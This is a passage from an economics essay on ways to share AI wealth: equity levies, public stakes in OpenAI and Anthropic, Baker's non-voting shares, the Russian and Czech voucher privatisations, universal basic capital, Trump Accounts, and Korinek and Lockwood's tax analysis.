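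Under Altman's levy, the original owners keep 97.5% of their stake each year, so it falls to half after about 27 years. Under Santens's, every 100 shares become 101.5 each year, and the original owners' stake falls to half after about 47 years. The table compares both with the Sanders bill.

| | Sanders bill | Altman, 2.5% a year | Santens, 1.5% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original owners' stake after 10 years | 50% | 78% | 86% |
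| After 30 years | 50% | 47% | 64% |
| After 50 years | 50% | 28% | 48% |
| Value lost on day one, if owners expect the levy to last | 50% | 33% | 23% |

The last row follows from the present value formula. If profits grow at a rate g while the owners' stake shrinks at a rate t, the payments they receive grow at roughly g − t. Their holding is then worth D/(r − g + t) instead of D/(r − g), so they lose

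**fraction lost = t/(r − g + t)**

With r at 8% and g at 3%, a levy of 2.5% costs the owners 2.5/7.5, or a third, of the company's value. Owners of faster-growing companies lose a larger share, because more of the profit arrives after the dilution has built up. If g is 5.5%, the same levy costs them half the company's value, as much as the Sanders bill would take on the first day.

### Investment, second thoughts and new companies

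A yearly levy also falls on whatever a company builds next. The $10 billion data centre from the earlier example has to earn 8% a year to attract investors. It has to earn 10.5% if their stake shrinks by 2.5% a year, and about 9.5% under Santens's levy. The data centre earns 11%, so the company would still build it, but one earning 9% would no longer be worthwhile under either plan. Borrowing would soften the effect, because dilution reduces the owners' part of the interest bill as fast as their part of the income.

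A single levy that nobody expects to be repeated leaves the required return at 8%. But the matching rule in the Sanders bill raises it to 16% for companies that sell shares to fund themselves. A 2.5% yearly levy would do these companies less harm.

Gradual levies give a government time to see their effects and adjust the rate. After five years at 2.5%, a fund that kept its shares would own about 12% of each company, and lawmakers could lower the rate if investment had fallen. They could also raise it. Santens suggests starting at 1.5% and moving to 2.5% and perhaps 3%, because an increase would be popular once people were receiving payments. But investors can also predict an increase. The data centre would have to earn almost 11% under a 3% levy, so an investor who expected the levy to reach 3% might decline to build it even while the levy was still 1.5%.

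If lawmakers repealed the levy after ten years, a fund that had kept its shares would still own 22% of each company, while Santens's fund would own nothing. He accepts this because he does not want the government to be a lasting shareholder in companies it regulates.

A one-time levy misses companies founded after it. If the next important AI company starts in 2030, a levy on the companies of 2026 won't apply to it. The Sanders bill would apply once the company's sales crossed the threshold, but with the sudden jump described earlier. Under a 2.5% levy, a $4 billion company would owe $100 million of shares in its first year instead of $2 billion, so its founders would have much less reason to keep it small.

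### Selling 1.5% of every company each year

Santens's plan requires buyers for $1.44 trillion of shares a year. He argues that slow, predictable sales would barely move prices, noting that US companies spent about $1.1 trillion buying back their own shares in 2025. But those buybacks are already part of today's demand, and the plan's sales would be in addition to existing ones. Selling in small daily amounts prevents a sudden drop, but investors would still have to own the extra 1.5% by the end of the year. With the multipliers of 1.5 to 6.5 described earlier, prices would end the first year about 2% to 10% lower than otherwise, unless recipients put much of the money back into shares. Private companies' shares would be harder to sell because they have no daily market.

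Most people would still gain, because the payment is $4,380 a year and a person would need $292,000 of shares to lose that much to 1.5% dilution. For a retirement account with 60% in shares, the break-even balance is about $490,000. A lasting fall in share prices would lower both break-even points.

### OpenAI's fund and the talks with the White House

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) introduced proposals that the company called "intentionally early and exploratory". The full document, released on 6 April, proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI growth. The fund would invest in AI companies and other businesses that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. The document did not specify where the fund's first assets would come from. By June, OpenAI had received more than 400 responses and was choosing researchers to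 fund.

According to Fortune (2026), Altman was privately pitching a government stake to officials before Sanders announced his bill. On 5 June President Trump told reporters that such a stake would be almost "a partnership with the American public". Axios' *Trump* (2026) reported that people in the industry were discussing stakes of 1% to 5%.

In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the government a 5% stake in the company. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that the talks were very preliminary and that OpenAI wanted other AI companies to give similar stakes. The shares might go into Trump accounts, which are the government's investment accounts for children, or into another vehicle. A few days later, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic and the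 White House had not discussed a stake.

No firm plan had followed by the autumn. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) reported that the White House had released no details as of July. At the end of October, Hornstein wrote in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that the public fund was still an idea, and expected some public pension plans to profit from Anthropic's stock market listing long before any such fund existed.

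### What a 5% stake would pay

OpenAI was worth about $852 billion at the time of the offer, according to Benzinga's *Trump's AI Portfolio May Be Getting A $42 Billion Upgrade* (2026). The table divides several possible stakes among 340 million people. It uses Anthropic's $1.75 trillion valuation after its first day of trading and the $14 trillion valuation that the Sanders estimate implies for the whole sector.

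| Public stake | Total value | Value per person | Yearly payment per person at a 5% payout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% of OpenAI | $8.5 billion | $25 | $1.25 |
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $125 | $6 |
| 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic | $130 billion | $383 | $19 |
| 5% of a $14 trillion sector | $700 billion | $2,059 | $103 |

OpenAI would have to be worth $136 trillion, about 160 times its value in July, for a 5% stake in it alone to pay everyone $1,000 a year. A 5% stake across the sector would pay more, but at $103 per person a year it would not replace a lost wage. The payments could grow a great deal if AI took over much of the economy, and the public would then benefit from having acquired its shares early.

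### Anthropic's proposals

Anthropic has tied its proposals to how much unemployment AI causes. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* summarises a framework from June 2026 with three cases:

- **About 5% unemployment.** The government would widen access to existing investment accounts and let them hold stakes in AI companies. They can now hold only index funds.
- **About 10%.** The priority would be larger unemployment benefits, with extra help for the industries that AI hits hardest.
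- **Unprecedented unemployment.** The government would need new taxes and might use a basic income, sovereign wealth funds or ways of sharing company equity.

Anthropic says it is less certain about the last case, and in the summary it does not offer the government any of its own shares. The company has instead promised $200 million for research and $150 million for a fellowship programme. In July it published *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026), which sets priorities for the research money. The two commitments total $350 million, while a 5% stake in Anthropic would be worth about $87.5 billion, 250 times as much.

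Waiting for high unemployment avoids building a large fund for a problem that may never occur. But waiting could be expensive if the state has to buy the shares, because the AI progress that puts people out of work may already have made the companies far more valuable.

### Baker's non-voting shares

Dean Baker opposes an AI wealth fund. In an essay for the think tank CEPR, he proposes instead that all corporations give the government non-voting shares in place of corporate income tax. The government's stake would equal the intended tax rate, which could be the current 21% or a higher rate such as 25% or 30%. The government would receive dividends and could sell shares in buybacks on the same terms as other shareholders.

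A company with 100 shares would issue about 27 new ones to give the government 21% of the total. From then on, whenever private shareholders received $79, the government would receive $21. Suppose a company earns $100 billion and pays it all to shareholders, but its accountants have reduced its taxable profit to $60 billion. A 21% income tax would raise $12.6 billion. The government's shares under Baker's proposal would bring in $21 billion, and the company could lower that amount only by paying private shareholders less.

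Owners who also run a company could still get around the rule by paying themselves high salaries instead of dividends, and a government without voting rights could not stop them. The timing of payments would also change. An AI company that puts all its profit into data centres would pay the government nothing that year, though the government's shares should gain value if the data centres succeed.

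Baker doesn't say what happens when a company later sells new shares. If the government gets none of them, companies could gradually dilute its stake. If companies must restore the stake to 21% with free shares, a project paid for with new shares must be worth at least 1.27 times its cost, which is a milder form of the problem with the Sanders matching rule. The government could avoid both problems by buying 21% of each new issue at the market price.

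### Whether a voluntary stake buys lighter regulation

Critics suspect that AI companies are offering shares to protect themselves. Prospect argues that giving up 5% could benefit Altman if it protected him against regulation or encouraged the government to ban Chinese competitors. It points to Norway, which still issues oil and gas licences in the Arctic while its oil fund pays for public services. Axios notes that a stake in OpenAI would also give the government a financial interest in decisions about whether to limit the release of the company's models.

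Altman's stated reason is that Americans should get more of the gains from AI. Defenders of public stakes can also reply that the government already profits through taxes when AI companies do. With a 21% tax on profits, a 5% stake would raise the government's claim on OpenAI's profits only from 21% to about 25%, so most of any dangerous temptation to protect those profits already exists.

That reply is weaker when companies compete. If a regulator blocks an OpenAI model and customers switch to Google, the government can collect similar taxes from Google, but its OpenAI shares lose value. Equal stakes in all the leading companies, which OpenAI says it wants, would reduce the incentive to favour one of them. The government would still have a reason to favour these companies over new competitors and to avoid regulating them strictly. Making the shares non-voting, as Baker suggests, would limit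 political control of the companies but not this financial interest. His plan avoids favouritism by giving the government the same percentage of every corporation.

No AI company has handed over a stake of this kind, so there is no record of how regulators would behave. The government's existing shareholdings in other industries are a poor guide. Congress gave the 2008 bank rescue fund a special inspector general and an oversight panel, but these shareholdings have neither, according to Fortune (2026). Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to Trump, has called the current holdings "like a down payment on a sovereign wealth fund".

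## Shares given to individuals: Russian and Czech vouchers and universal basic capital

A state can give shares directly to individuals, whereas no Swedish citizen personally owned any part of the wage-earner funds. From 1992, Russia and Czechoslovakia offered their citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Within a few years, managers and investment funds controlled most of those companies. Advocates of universal basic capital now want to give people shares so that everyone owns part of what AI earns.

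### How Russia's vouchers became shares

From October 1992, every Russian, including children, could collect a voucher from a local savings bank for 25 roubles, about five US cents. Its face value was 10,000 roubles, or roughly $20 to $25. People had collected almost 97% of about 150 million vouchers by the end of January 1993, according to Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny's *Privatizing Russia* (1993). The three economists, who took part in the reform, considered the voucher auctions a great success.

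The number of shares a voucher could buy depended on the company's auction, not on the voucher's face value. Each company auctioned some of its shares for vouchers only, and every voucher bid in the auction usually bought the same number of shares. The average company offered about 11,000 shares, or 22% of its total, and received 5,300 vouchers, so each voucher bought about two shares. People who did not want to bid could exchange their voucher for shares in an investment fund or sell it for cash.

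Russian vouchers sold for less than $10 in the first half of 1993. At $8 a voucher, the average auction valued a company with 1,300 workers at about $190,000. Boycko and colleagues calculated that auction prices valued all of Russian industry at $5 billion to $10 billion, or $33 to $67 for each voucher issued. At auction prices, the truck maker ZIL, which had 103,000 workers and valuable land in Moscow, was worth about $16 million.

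The amount people received for their vouchers depended heavily on when they sold. The price rose to nearly 50,000 roubles on 25 March 1994 and fell to 20,000 by 1 June, according to The Moscow Times' *The Voucher a Compromise That Worked*.

Several kinds of buyers collected vouchers in bulk. By mid-1993, about 550 investment funds had collected 25 million of them, a sixth of the total. Traders who had made money in the previous few years bought blocks on the exchanges, and foreigners bought through Russian intermediaries. At ZIL, seven investors who apparently had business ties bought 28% of the company in one auction.

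### The advantage for managers and workers

Most shares never reached the auctions. Managers and workers had enough support in parliament to block the programme, so the reformers offered them a choice of generous terms. In 78% of companies, managers and workers chose to buy 51% of the shares, all with votes, at 1.7 times their value in the company's July 1992 accounts. Rapid inflation had made that price very low, and they could pay with vouchers or the company's retained profit. In another 21% of companies, workers took a quarter of the shares free but without votes.

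The programme offered everyone the same voucher, but factory workers also got a cheap stake in their factories. Teachers and nurses did not, because the law did not allow privatisation in health and education. The resulting inequality was large.

Boycko and colleagues report two small surveys of 55 companies, which found that insiders ended up with 61% to 70% of the shares. In one survey, managers held about 17%, more than they had received at the start, because they bought shares at auction and from their workers, sometimes with loans from the company. Managers also controlled many of their workers' votes, and some threatened to dismiss workers who supported an outside investor.

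When the programme ended in July 1994, 40 million Russians owned company shares, according to Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny's book *Privatizing Russia*. Ten years later, few Russians had any idea what had happened to those shares or how a handful of billionaires had come to own so much of the economy, The Irish Times reported in *Why privatisation is still a dirty word to Russians*.

Many of the largest fortunes came from a separate transfer. In 1995 the government borrowed money from a few banks and pledged its shares in oil and metal companies, such as Yukos and Norilsk Nickel, as security. It did not repay the loans, and the banks then sold the shares cheaply, mostly to companies linked to themselves. These loans-for-shares deals gave ordinary citizens no shares, so they are weak evidence of what happens when a state hands out capital equally.

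### Bidding with points in Czechoslovakia

In the Czechoslovak scheme, adults bought a book of 1,000 points for 1,000 crowns, a little under a third of the average monthly wage. *Using vouchers to privatize an economy* (Svejnar and Singer, 1994) reports that 8.57 million people bought one. The 1,491 companies on offer had a book value of 300 billion crowns, or 35,000 crowns (about $1,280) per buyer.

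Bidding took place in five rounds between May and December 1992. In the first, 100 points bought three shares in any company, whatever it was worth. Officials then adjusted the prices:

- If people wanted fewer shares than a company offered, they received them, and the price of the rest fell.
- If they wanted up to 25% more than it offered, individuals received all they had asked for, and the funds shared what was left. Each fund had to get at least 80% of its bid.
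- If demand was higher still, everyone got their points back, and the price rose for the next round.

The price differences soon became large. A full book of 1,000 points bought 30 shares in the first round. In the second it bought between 2.5 and 100, depending on the company, and by the third it bought 970 shares in the least popular companies. After five rounds people had bought 93% of the shares. Individuals who waited did better on average than the funds, which spent more of their points early, before prices fell.

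Most people placed at least some of their points with investment funds, in return for shares in the funds. The funds received 72% of all points, and the 13 largest received 56% of that, or about 40% of all the points in the country. A second wave, held in 1994 in the Czech Republic alone, covered 861 companies, and people again placed most of their points with funds.

### How insiders emptied companies

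Czech law stopped funds under the same management from together owning more than 20% of a company. It also capped the managers' yearly fee at 2% of the fund's value, according to *Institutional Investors in the Czech Voucher Privatisation* (Šuterová, 2020). These limits gave fund managers a strong incentive to steal from a company and little reason to improve it.

Suppose a fund owns 20% of a factory worth 100 million crowns. If the fund's managers work hard and raise the factory's value by 10 million, the fund gains 2 million, and their fee rises by at most 40,000 crowns a year. If they instead get the factory to pay 1 million too much to a trading company they own, they keep the whole million. The fund loses 200,000 crowns, and the factory's other owners lose the rest. Czechs called this tunnelling, as if the managers had carried the assets out through an underground passage.

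Estimates of how common tunnelling was differ. Šuterová compared the share prices of 149 funds with the Prague market as a whole and concluded that tunnelling was less extensive than people believe. Even so, 27 of the funds were guilty of fraud. The comparison can detect managers who robbed their own fund, but it would miss much of the damage if they robbed the companies the fund invested in, because that would also lower the market index. It also excludes funds that never traded on the exchange.

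The losses went beyond outright theft from shareholders. Cull, Matesova and Shirley (2001), in *Ownership Structure and the Temptation to Loot*, found that people in control of larger privatised companies borrowed heavily with no intention of repaying and used the loans for themselves. They could do this because state-controlled banks gave these companies easy credit and had little incentive to make them repay. Taxpayers, including people who had never bought a voucher book, therefore bore part of the loss.

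### Who owned the companies afterwards

IR Impact's *Governance Czech-Up* (1996) reported that by April 1996 about 15 funds owned two thirds of all shares on the Prague exchange. Funds had sold their small stakes and built up larger ones, a shift Czechs nicknamed the "third wave". Kočenda's *Development of Ownership Structure and its Effect on Performance* found that ownership was quite concentrated in 1996 and became steadily more so until 1999. It also found that the largest owner usually decided what a company did.

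Concentrated ownership may have helped the companies themselves. Kočenda and Svejnar's *Ownership and Firm Performance after Large-Scale Privatization* found that companies with concentrated foreign ownership had higher sales and profit than state-owned ones. Domestic private owners cut sales and labour costs without raising profit. However, foreign buyers may have picked the companies with the best prospects. Hanousek, Kočenda and Svejnar's *Origin and concentration* (2007) tried to correct for this by studying how performance changed over time and using statistical stand-ins for ownership. The effects became smaller, but concentrated ownership often still helped. An earlier version of that study found that many kinds of private owner did no better than the state.

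A government that wants to spread wealth and have well-run companies therefore faces a conflict. A large owner has a reason to supervise managers, while thousands of small owners each leave the job to someone else. The Czech evidence does not suggest that the companies would have been more productive if every share had stayed with its first owner.

### Poverty, missing information or weak law

Ordinary people may have lost their shares because they needed cash, because they could not judge the companies, or because the law did not protect small owners. Comparing Russia and the Czech Republic helps separate these causes.

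Many Russians wanted cash. In an informal 1992 newspaper poll, as many as 80% of those asked planned to sell their vouchers, according to The Moscow Times' *Privatization Gets Off to Slow Start*. But need for cash doesn't explain why investment funds gained control of most Czech points, which Czechs could not legally sell. It also doesn't explain why Russian shares were so cheap. Boycko and colleagues point out that perhaps $15 billion left Russia in 1992 and that foreigners could bid freely. If shares worth $100 were selling for $1 only because Russians were poor, rich buyers had every reason to buy them.

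Lack of information explains more of the Czech result. *Investment Privatization* reports that few citizens knew enough to value the companies, and aggressive advertising by the funds persuaded people to invest through them. Bidders did have published accounts, and Svejnar and Singer found that both individuals and funds bid more for profitable companies and less for indebted ones. Using a fund was a sensible way to spread risk, but people who could not value the companies were also unable to judge the fund managers.

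Weak legal protection for shareholders probably reduced the value of the shares more than anything else. In 1993, American manufacturers had a market value of about $100,000 per worker, and Russian ones about $100. Boycko and colleagues attribute a factor of ten in this thousandfold gap to Russia's lower productivity and living standards. They attribute the remaining factor of 100 to an expectation that workers, managers and the government would take about 99% of the value due to outside shareholders. Managers rigged votes, changed company charters illegally and refused to record share purchases, so a buyer could pay for shares and never become their legal owner.

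The 99% is a rough figure for everything the economists could not otherwise explain. Some of the gap may reflect the high returns investors want in any country with rapid inflation. But the voucher price doubled after President Yeltsin won a referendum in April 1993, and more than doubled after he dissolved parliament that autumn. The factories had not changed, and Russians had not suddenly become richer. The economists thought the second rise showed that investors felt their property was safer.

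A plan to give Americans AI shares could avoid much of the damage from the last two causes. With an index fund, people wouldn't have to choose companies, and US courts protect small shareholders far better than Russian courts did in 1993. But many Americans would still need cash, so most plans for universal basic capital limit the sale of shares.

### Universal basic capital for the AI age

Berggruen and Gardels, in *Universal Basic Capital*, argue that a basic income leaves ownership as unequal as before because it only redistributes what owners earn. They would give everyone an account in a large investment fund, so that people build their own wealth as AI replaces wages. They call this "pre-distribution", but someone would still have to fund the first deposit.

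They would raise some of the money through a "data dividend", a tax on companies that profit from the public's data. A study for the Berggruen Institute, the think tank behind the proposal, estimated that a 1% tax on revenue from such data in California would have raised $434 million a year, based on 2021 figures. This is about $11 for each of 39 million Californians, and at that rate the state would need 90 years to put $1,000 into everyone's account. Berggruen and Gardels expect much more revenue now that AI companies have grown, and they mention that companies could contribute shares instead of paying the tax.

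Berggruen and Gardels also suggest opening government workers' savings plans to everyone, with the government adding a deposit worth 1% of the saver's own. This would mainly help people who can already save, a difficulty they acknowledge, citing a survey in which half of Americans had less than $500 in savings. They admire Australia's compulsory pension accounts, which hold nearly $4.2 trillion, but contributions to those accounts are tied to employment and would shrink if AI replaced workers.

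In May 2026 the Governor of California's office announced, in *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026), that the state would explore "universal basic capital concepts". The order itself, *Executive Order N-6-26* (State of California, 2026), is more cautious and does not use the phrase. It gives the state's labour agency 180 days, until 17 November, to review severance pay and other compensation for displaced workers, including "stock or other forms of equity". It also tells the state's business office to look for ways to support employee-owned companies.

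Neither measure would be universal, because shares given as severance pay would go only to people who lose a job, and employee ownership helps only employees. A worker whose employer fails because of AI might also receive shares in the failing company.

### Trump Accounts and the size of the first deposit

The United States already gives some children starting capital. Under a 2025 law, the government puts $1,000 into a Trump Account for each citizen born from 2025 to 2028, and the money goes into funds that track the US stock market. Families can add up to $5,000 a year, and nobody can withdraw money before the child turns 18, according to Berggruen and Gardels.

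The table shows what an account would hold, before taxes and fees, if it earned 8% a year and the family paid in at the end of each year.

| Family adds each year | Balance at 18 | Yearly income at a 5% payout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | $4,000 | $200 |
| $500 | $22,700 | $1,140 |
| $5,000 | $191,000 | $9,560 |

With inflation of 3% a year, the $4,000 would buy what about $2,350 buys today. That might pay for a training course, but it would not replace a wage. The accounts could widen inequality among children, since a child whose family pays in the maximum would end up with 48 times as much as one whose family adds nothing.

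Advisers to the programme have discussed lending the $1,000 without interest and taking it back after 18 years. At an 8% return, the account would grow to about $4,000, and the child would keep about $3,000. The loan would be worth $750 to the child today, three quarters as much as the grant, and each repayment could fund another child's account.

### What a ban on selling costs

If people can never sell their shares, a one-time grant becomes a claim to income. Suppose everyone receives $20,000 of shares that pay $1,000 in the first year and 3% more each year after that. An owner who cannot sell receives the same money as someone with a yearly state payment that starts at $1,000 and grows at the same rate. Borrowing against the shares would also have to be banned, because otherwise a lender could pay the owner now and collect the dividends for decades.

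The ban on selling protects people from selling in a panic for a few dollars, as many Russians may have done, but it costs people in urgent need the most. For someone paying 20% interest on a debt, the income from those shares has a present value of about $5,900, so being unable to sell them costs that person about $14,100.

The cost is higher still for shares of a company that reinvests most of its profit, as many AI companies do. Suppose the $20,000 of shares pays only $200 in the first year, but the payments grow by 7% a year. An investor who wants an 8% return would still value the shares at $20,000. To the person with the 20% debt, the locked shares are worth about $1,540.

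Locking up the money temporarily can cost a family almost as much as locking it up permanently. At 8% a year, $1,000 in a Trump Account grows to about $4,000 after 18 years, but to a family with debts at 20%, that $4,000 is worth about $150 today. In the first year the account earns $80, while paying down debt with the $1,000 would save the family $200 in interest.

Governments can soften the ban by letting owners sell 5% of their remaining shares each year. The $20,000 would then bring in $1,000 in the first year, even if the company paid no dividends. If the share price rose by 8% a year, the payment would grow by about 2.6% a year. Exceptions for illness or eviction would help in emergencies, but officials would have to check claims. For decades, Mexico kept a stricter ban on selling land it gave to farmers. The later evidence on cash grants is relevant to whether people need such protection.

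If a lock-up on shares ends for everyone on the same day, the problem of very large share sales returns. In Czechoslovakia, ministers backed a bill to ban trading in voucher shares for several years, according to *Market with Vouchers and Investment Funds*. Shareholders might all have sold when the ban expired. Trump Accounts spread sales out because children turn 18 at different times.

Trammell and Ho give a reason to restrict sales even when an owner would be better off selling. If many people sell to a few rich buyers, those buyers may gain political power over everyone, including people who kept their shares. The seller does not bear that harm. The argument is strongest for voting shares and hardly applies to a holding that provides only money.

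### Whether owning shares is safer than relying on the state

A basic income lasts only as long as the government is willing to pay it. Trammell and Ho describe the worry that this willingness may depend on people's work. Industrial employers needed healthy, literate workers who lived close together, and such workers could organise and strike. Democracy and the welfare state grew in those conditions. If robots do all the work, people can no longer put pressure on anyone by striking, and governments may have less reason to keep paying.

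Huang and Manning argue in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* that citizens have some influence over governments because governments need them to earn money and pay taxes. That influence would weaken if the money came from AI companies instead. They want to spread ownership early because, by the time people need a basic income, the owners of AI may be powerful enough to refuse to pay the taxes that would fund it.

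Trammell and Ho rank plans by how much control over capital they give citizens. A basic income gives them control only through elections. A sovereign wealth fund adds the rights of a shareholder, including dividends from a company that has moved abroad. Universal basic capital gives those rights to people directly. The plan that ranks highest would give each citizen a device to shut down a particular machine, much as a worker can stop working. Trammell and Ho admit that this may sound cartoonish and would carry immense risks, but it illustrates control that does not depend on the cooperation of a company or a court.

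They also think the worry may be too fatalistic. Almost every developed country makes large payments to elderly, disabled and very poor people whose work has little market value, and these payments need not stop. This is evidence that governments support people without needing their labour. But these payments exist in societies where most adults work, vote and expect to grow old. Nobody yet knows whether a state would keep supporting most of its citizens if it needed almost none of them to work.

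Legal ownership depends on the state too. Courts have to enforce it, and a hostile government could tax dividends at 100%. But a government usually has to do something more drastic to take back property than to cut a payment. Britain's Child Trust Fund gave children locked savings accounts. When the government ended the scheme in 2011 to save money, children who already had accounts kept them, while those born later got nothing. By April 2023 the accounts were worth £9 billion, of which the government had contributed £2 billion, according to Berggruen and Gardels.

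### How much power small shareholders have

Voting rights protect shareholders less than legal title does. If 340 million Americans shared half of a $2 trillion company equally, each would own about $2,940 of it. A decision that raised the company's value by 1% would earn each of them $29, and no single vote would decide it, so few people would spend an evening studying the proposal. If only one in twenty voted and all the other shareholders did, the public's half would account for less than 5% of the votes cast, compared with 50% if a state fund held and voted the same shares.

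The Russian experience was worse than this arithmetic suggests. Workers and managers together owned a majority of most companies in the surveys, but managers organised the workers' votes to protect their own jobs. Even outside investors with sizeable stakes often lost to them. A former employee of the Vladimir Tractor Works bought 6% of the company and stood for chief executive, but lost to the existing manager. Large funds were better at making themselves heard, and one, Alpha Capital, campaigned for companies to pay dividends.

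Czech citizens mostly held their shares through funds, so the fund managers voted those shares. Trump Accounts work the same way, because an index fund's managers normally vote the shares it holds. A child with an account therefore owns wealth but has almost no say over an AI company. Trammell and Ho accept that an active, democratically run state fund might give citizens more control in practice than millions of separate holdings.

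They also mention rules that would let small shareholders veto certain changes to company policy. If the veto covered deals between a company and its managers, it would address the kind of theft Czech shareholders suffered. Small shareholders would still need someone to find the suspicious deals and a court willing to block them.

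## Taxing AI income year by year: Korinek and Lockwood's analysis and the Windfall Clause

A government that taxes AI income each year does not have to take, value or sell any shares. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centres, chips, data, robots, windfall profits and tokens, the small units of text that AI models process.

Existing tax systems depend heavily on work. *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger, 2026) reports that taxes on labour raise two thirds of US federal revenue. Korinek and Lockwood consider what could replace these taxes at two stages of AI development. In the first, machines do most of the work, but people own the machines and spend the income. In the second, AI systems produce most output and also use much of it for purposes that don't benefit people.

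### Why labour taxes would raise less

A tax on wages cannot raise more than all wages put together, and a high rate also leads people to work less. Korinek and Lockwood combine the two limits in one formula. Call the capital share α, and suppose people work ε% less when the fraction of their wages they keep falls by 1%. The most a labour tax can raise, as a fraction of output, is then

**maximum revenue = (1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α))**

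The table uses ε = 0.5.

| Capital share | Tax rate on wages that raises the most | Revenue as a share of output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 77% | 46% |
| 70% | 87% | 26% |
| 90% | 95% | 10% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 1% |

All US taxes together now raise about 25% of output. On these assumptions, if the capital share rose above 71%, labour taxes alone could not raise that much, even at rates higher than any government would try.

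Revenue in dollars might still grow. If output rose tenfold while the capital share went from 40% to 90%, the maximum revenue would roughly double. Korinek and Lockwood accept this possibility but expect governments to look for other revenue anyway, because the gap between workers and owners would have widened.

### Why consumption taxes come first

A consumption tax applies to income from any source once people spend it, and it does not penalise them for waiting. Suppose $100 saved at 8% grows to $1,006 over 30 years. A 25% sales tax takes a fifth of what that money can buy, the same share as in the first year. A 30% tax on the yearly return lowers the return to 5.6%, leaving the saver with $513. That tax costs the saver 2% of their buying power after one year but 49% after 30, so it encourages people to spend early. It also slows capital accumulation, because the missing $493 would have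 paid for machines.

In their model, Korinek and Lockwood prove that a government can always replace a tax on the normal return with a higher consumption tax in a way that benefits some people and harms nobody. If nobody earned wages any more, a consumption tax could in theory nearly eliminate inequality. For example, suppose an economy has two people, one of whom owns all the machines, which make 100 units of goods a year, and the government splits the revenue from a consumption tax equally between them. With a 25% tax, the owner gets 90 units and the other person 10. With a 300% tax the split is 62.5 to 37.5, and with a 900% tax it is 55 to 45. The tax does not weaken the owner's incentive to invest, because the rate is the same every year.

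Real governments could not charge a 900% consumption tax, because people would buy on the black market or make things at home. Korinek and Lockwood note that even an ordinary consumption tax favours washing dishes by hand over buying a dishwasher. Where such problems limit the rate, Korinek and Lockwood would add a moderate tax on capital income, because a small one redistributes money and does very little harm. Replacing all current US taxes would take a consumption tax of about 37.5%.

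An unexpected rise in a consumption tax also works partly as a levy on existing wealth. Unlike the levies described earlier, it doesn't require anyone to sell anything, and the state collects only as owners spend. This is a weakness if the aim is to tax very large fortunes soon. An owner with $100 billion who buys $100 million of goods a year would pay $25 million under a 25% tax, or 0.025% of their wealth.

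Korinek and Lockwood would let governments tax tokens and robot services in the first stage if only final consumers pay the tax. They would mostly save taxes on chips and robots for the second stage, because those taxes make production more expensive and discourage investment.

### When a tax works like a silent shareholding

A tax on rent, the return above what investors need, does not discourage any worthwhile project. Korinek and Lockwood write that rent in an AI economy might come from land, radio spectrum, satellite orbits, datasets that nobody can copy, or a lack of competition. Taxing natural resources alone would not raise much. Trammell puts their share of world income at about 5%, and a tax that took more than that would make the resources worthless to own. Most of the rent from AI would probably have to come from market power, which is hard to measure.

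A cash-flow tax avoids having to measure it. A company deducts the full cost of an investment in the year it pays for it but cannot deduct interest, and if its cash flow is negative, the government pays it a refund. The $10 billion data centre from the earlier example earns $1.1 billion a year. With a 30% tax, the government refunds $3 billion of the cost and then collects $330 million a year. The owners have put in $7 billion and receive $770 million a year, an 11% return, which is the same as without the tax.

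In general, if a project costs I and its later income has a present value of V, a cash-flow tax at rate t leaves the owners with

**net gain = (1 − t) × (V − I)**

This is positive whenever V is larger than I, so the tax never makes a profitable project unprofitable. The government is like an investor with a non-voting stake of t, who pays that fraction of every cost and receives that fraction of every payout. Baker's plan to replace the corporate income tax with non-voting shares uses much the same idea.

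For existing companies, a 30% cash-flow tax matches a 30% shareholding only if the government gets its shares free. This is because the government collects 30% of what data centres built before the tax earn, without having refunded any of their cost. For the $2 trillion company, the tax is worth $600 billion to the public on the first day, as much as 30% of the shares. The tax therefore combines a one-time levy on old capital with a fair partnership in new projects.

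Tax offices seldom refund losses in full, so the government usually takes a larger share of gains than it bears of losses. Suppose a $10 billion project has an even chance of being worth $24 billion or nothing, for an average gain of $2 billion before tax. Under a 30% tax with full refunds, the owners make $9.8 billion if it succeeds and lose $7 billion if it fails, an average gain of $1.4 billion. Without refunds, they lose the whole $10 billion if it fails, which leaves an average loss of $0.1 billion. A large company could deduct the loss from its other profits, but a start-up without other profits could not, so a tax without refunds would protect dominant companies.

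Under a 30% tax with refunds, a company that takes in $100 billion after running costs and spends $150 billion on data centres would receive $15 billion from the government that year. Voters who wanted AI companies to share their wealth might find this hard to accept, even though a shareholder with a 30% stake would have to contribute the same amount.

The tax also stops matching a stake if companies can deduct interest. The government would then be paying part of the interest as well as part of the data centre's cost, so a company that borrowed at 8% to build it could break even at a return of 5.6%.

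A later government can also change the tax rate, whereas a stake stays at the same percentage. If the tax rises from 30% to 50% after the data centre opens, the owners receive $550 million a year on their $7 billion, or 7.9%, slightly less than they needed. Investors who expected this increase would not build the data centre, which is the time inconsistency problem again. According to *Capital Taxation in the Middle of History* (Hemel 2024), standard theory recommends a capital tax of zero before anyone has saved and 100% once all saving is finished, and governments are always somewhere between those two times.

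### Harvesting an economy that AI owns

In the second stage, consumption taxes may miss most of the economy. A few owners with more than they could ever spend might reinvest nearly everything, or AI systems might gather resources for aims of their own. Korinek and Lockwood study an extreme version, in which a single AI entity owns all capital and people live entirely on tax revenue. Each year:

- the AI spends a fixed fraction of output in ways that no tax can reach and that benefit no human
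- the government takes a fraction τ of what is left, and people consume it
- the rest becomes next year's capital

People's satisfaction grows with the logarithm of their consumption, so doubling it is worth the same to a rich person as to a poor one. Satisfaction next year counts β times as much as satisfaction now. The tax rate affects total satisfaction, added up over all future years, through two terms:

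**ln τ/(1 − β) + β ln(1 − τ)/(1 − β)²**

A higher τ raises the first term, because people get a larger slice each year. It lowers the second, because there is less capital in every later year. The sum is largest when

**τ = 1 − β**

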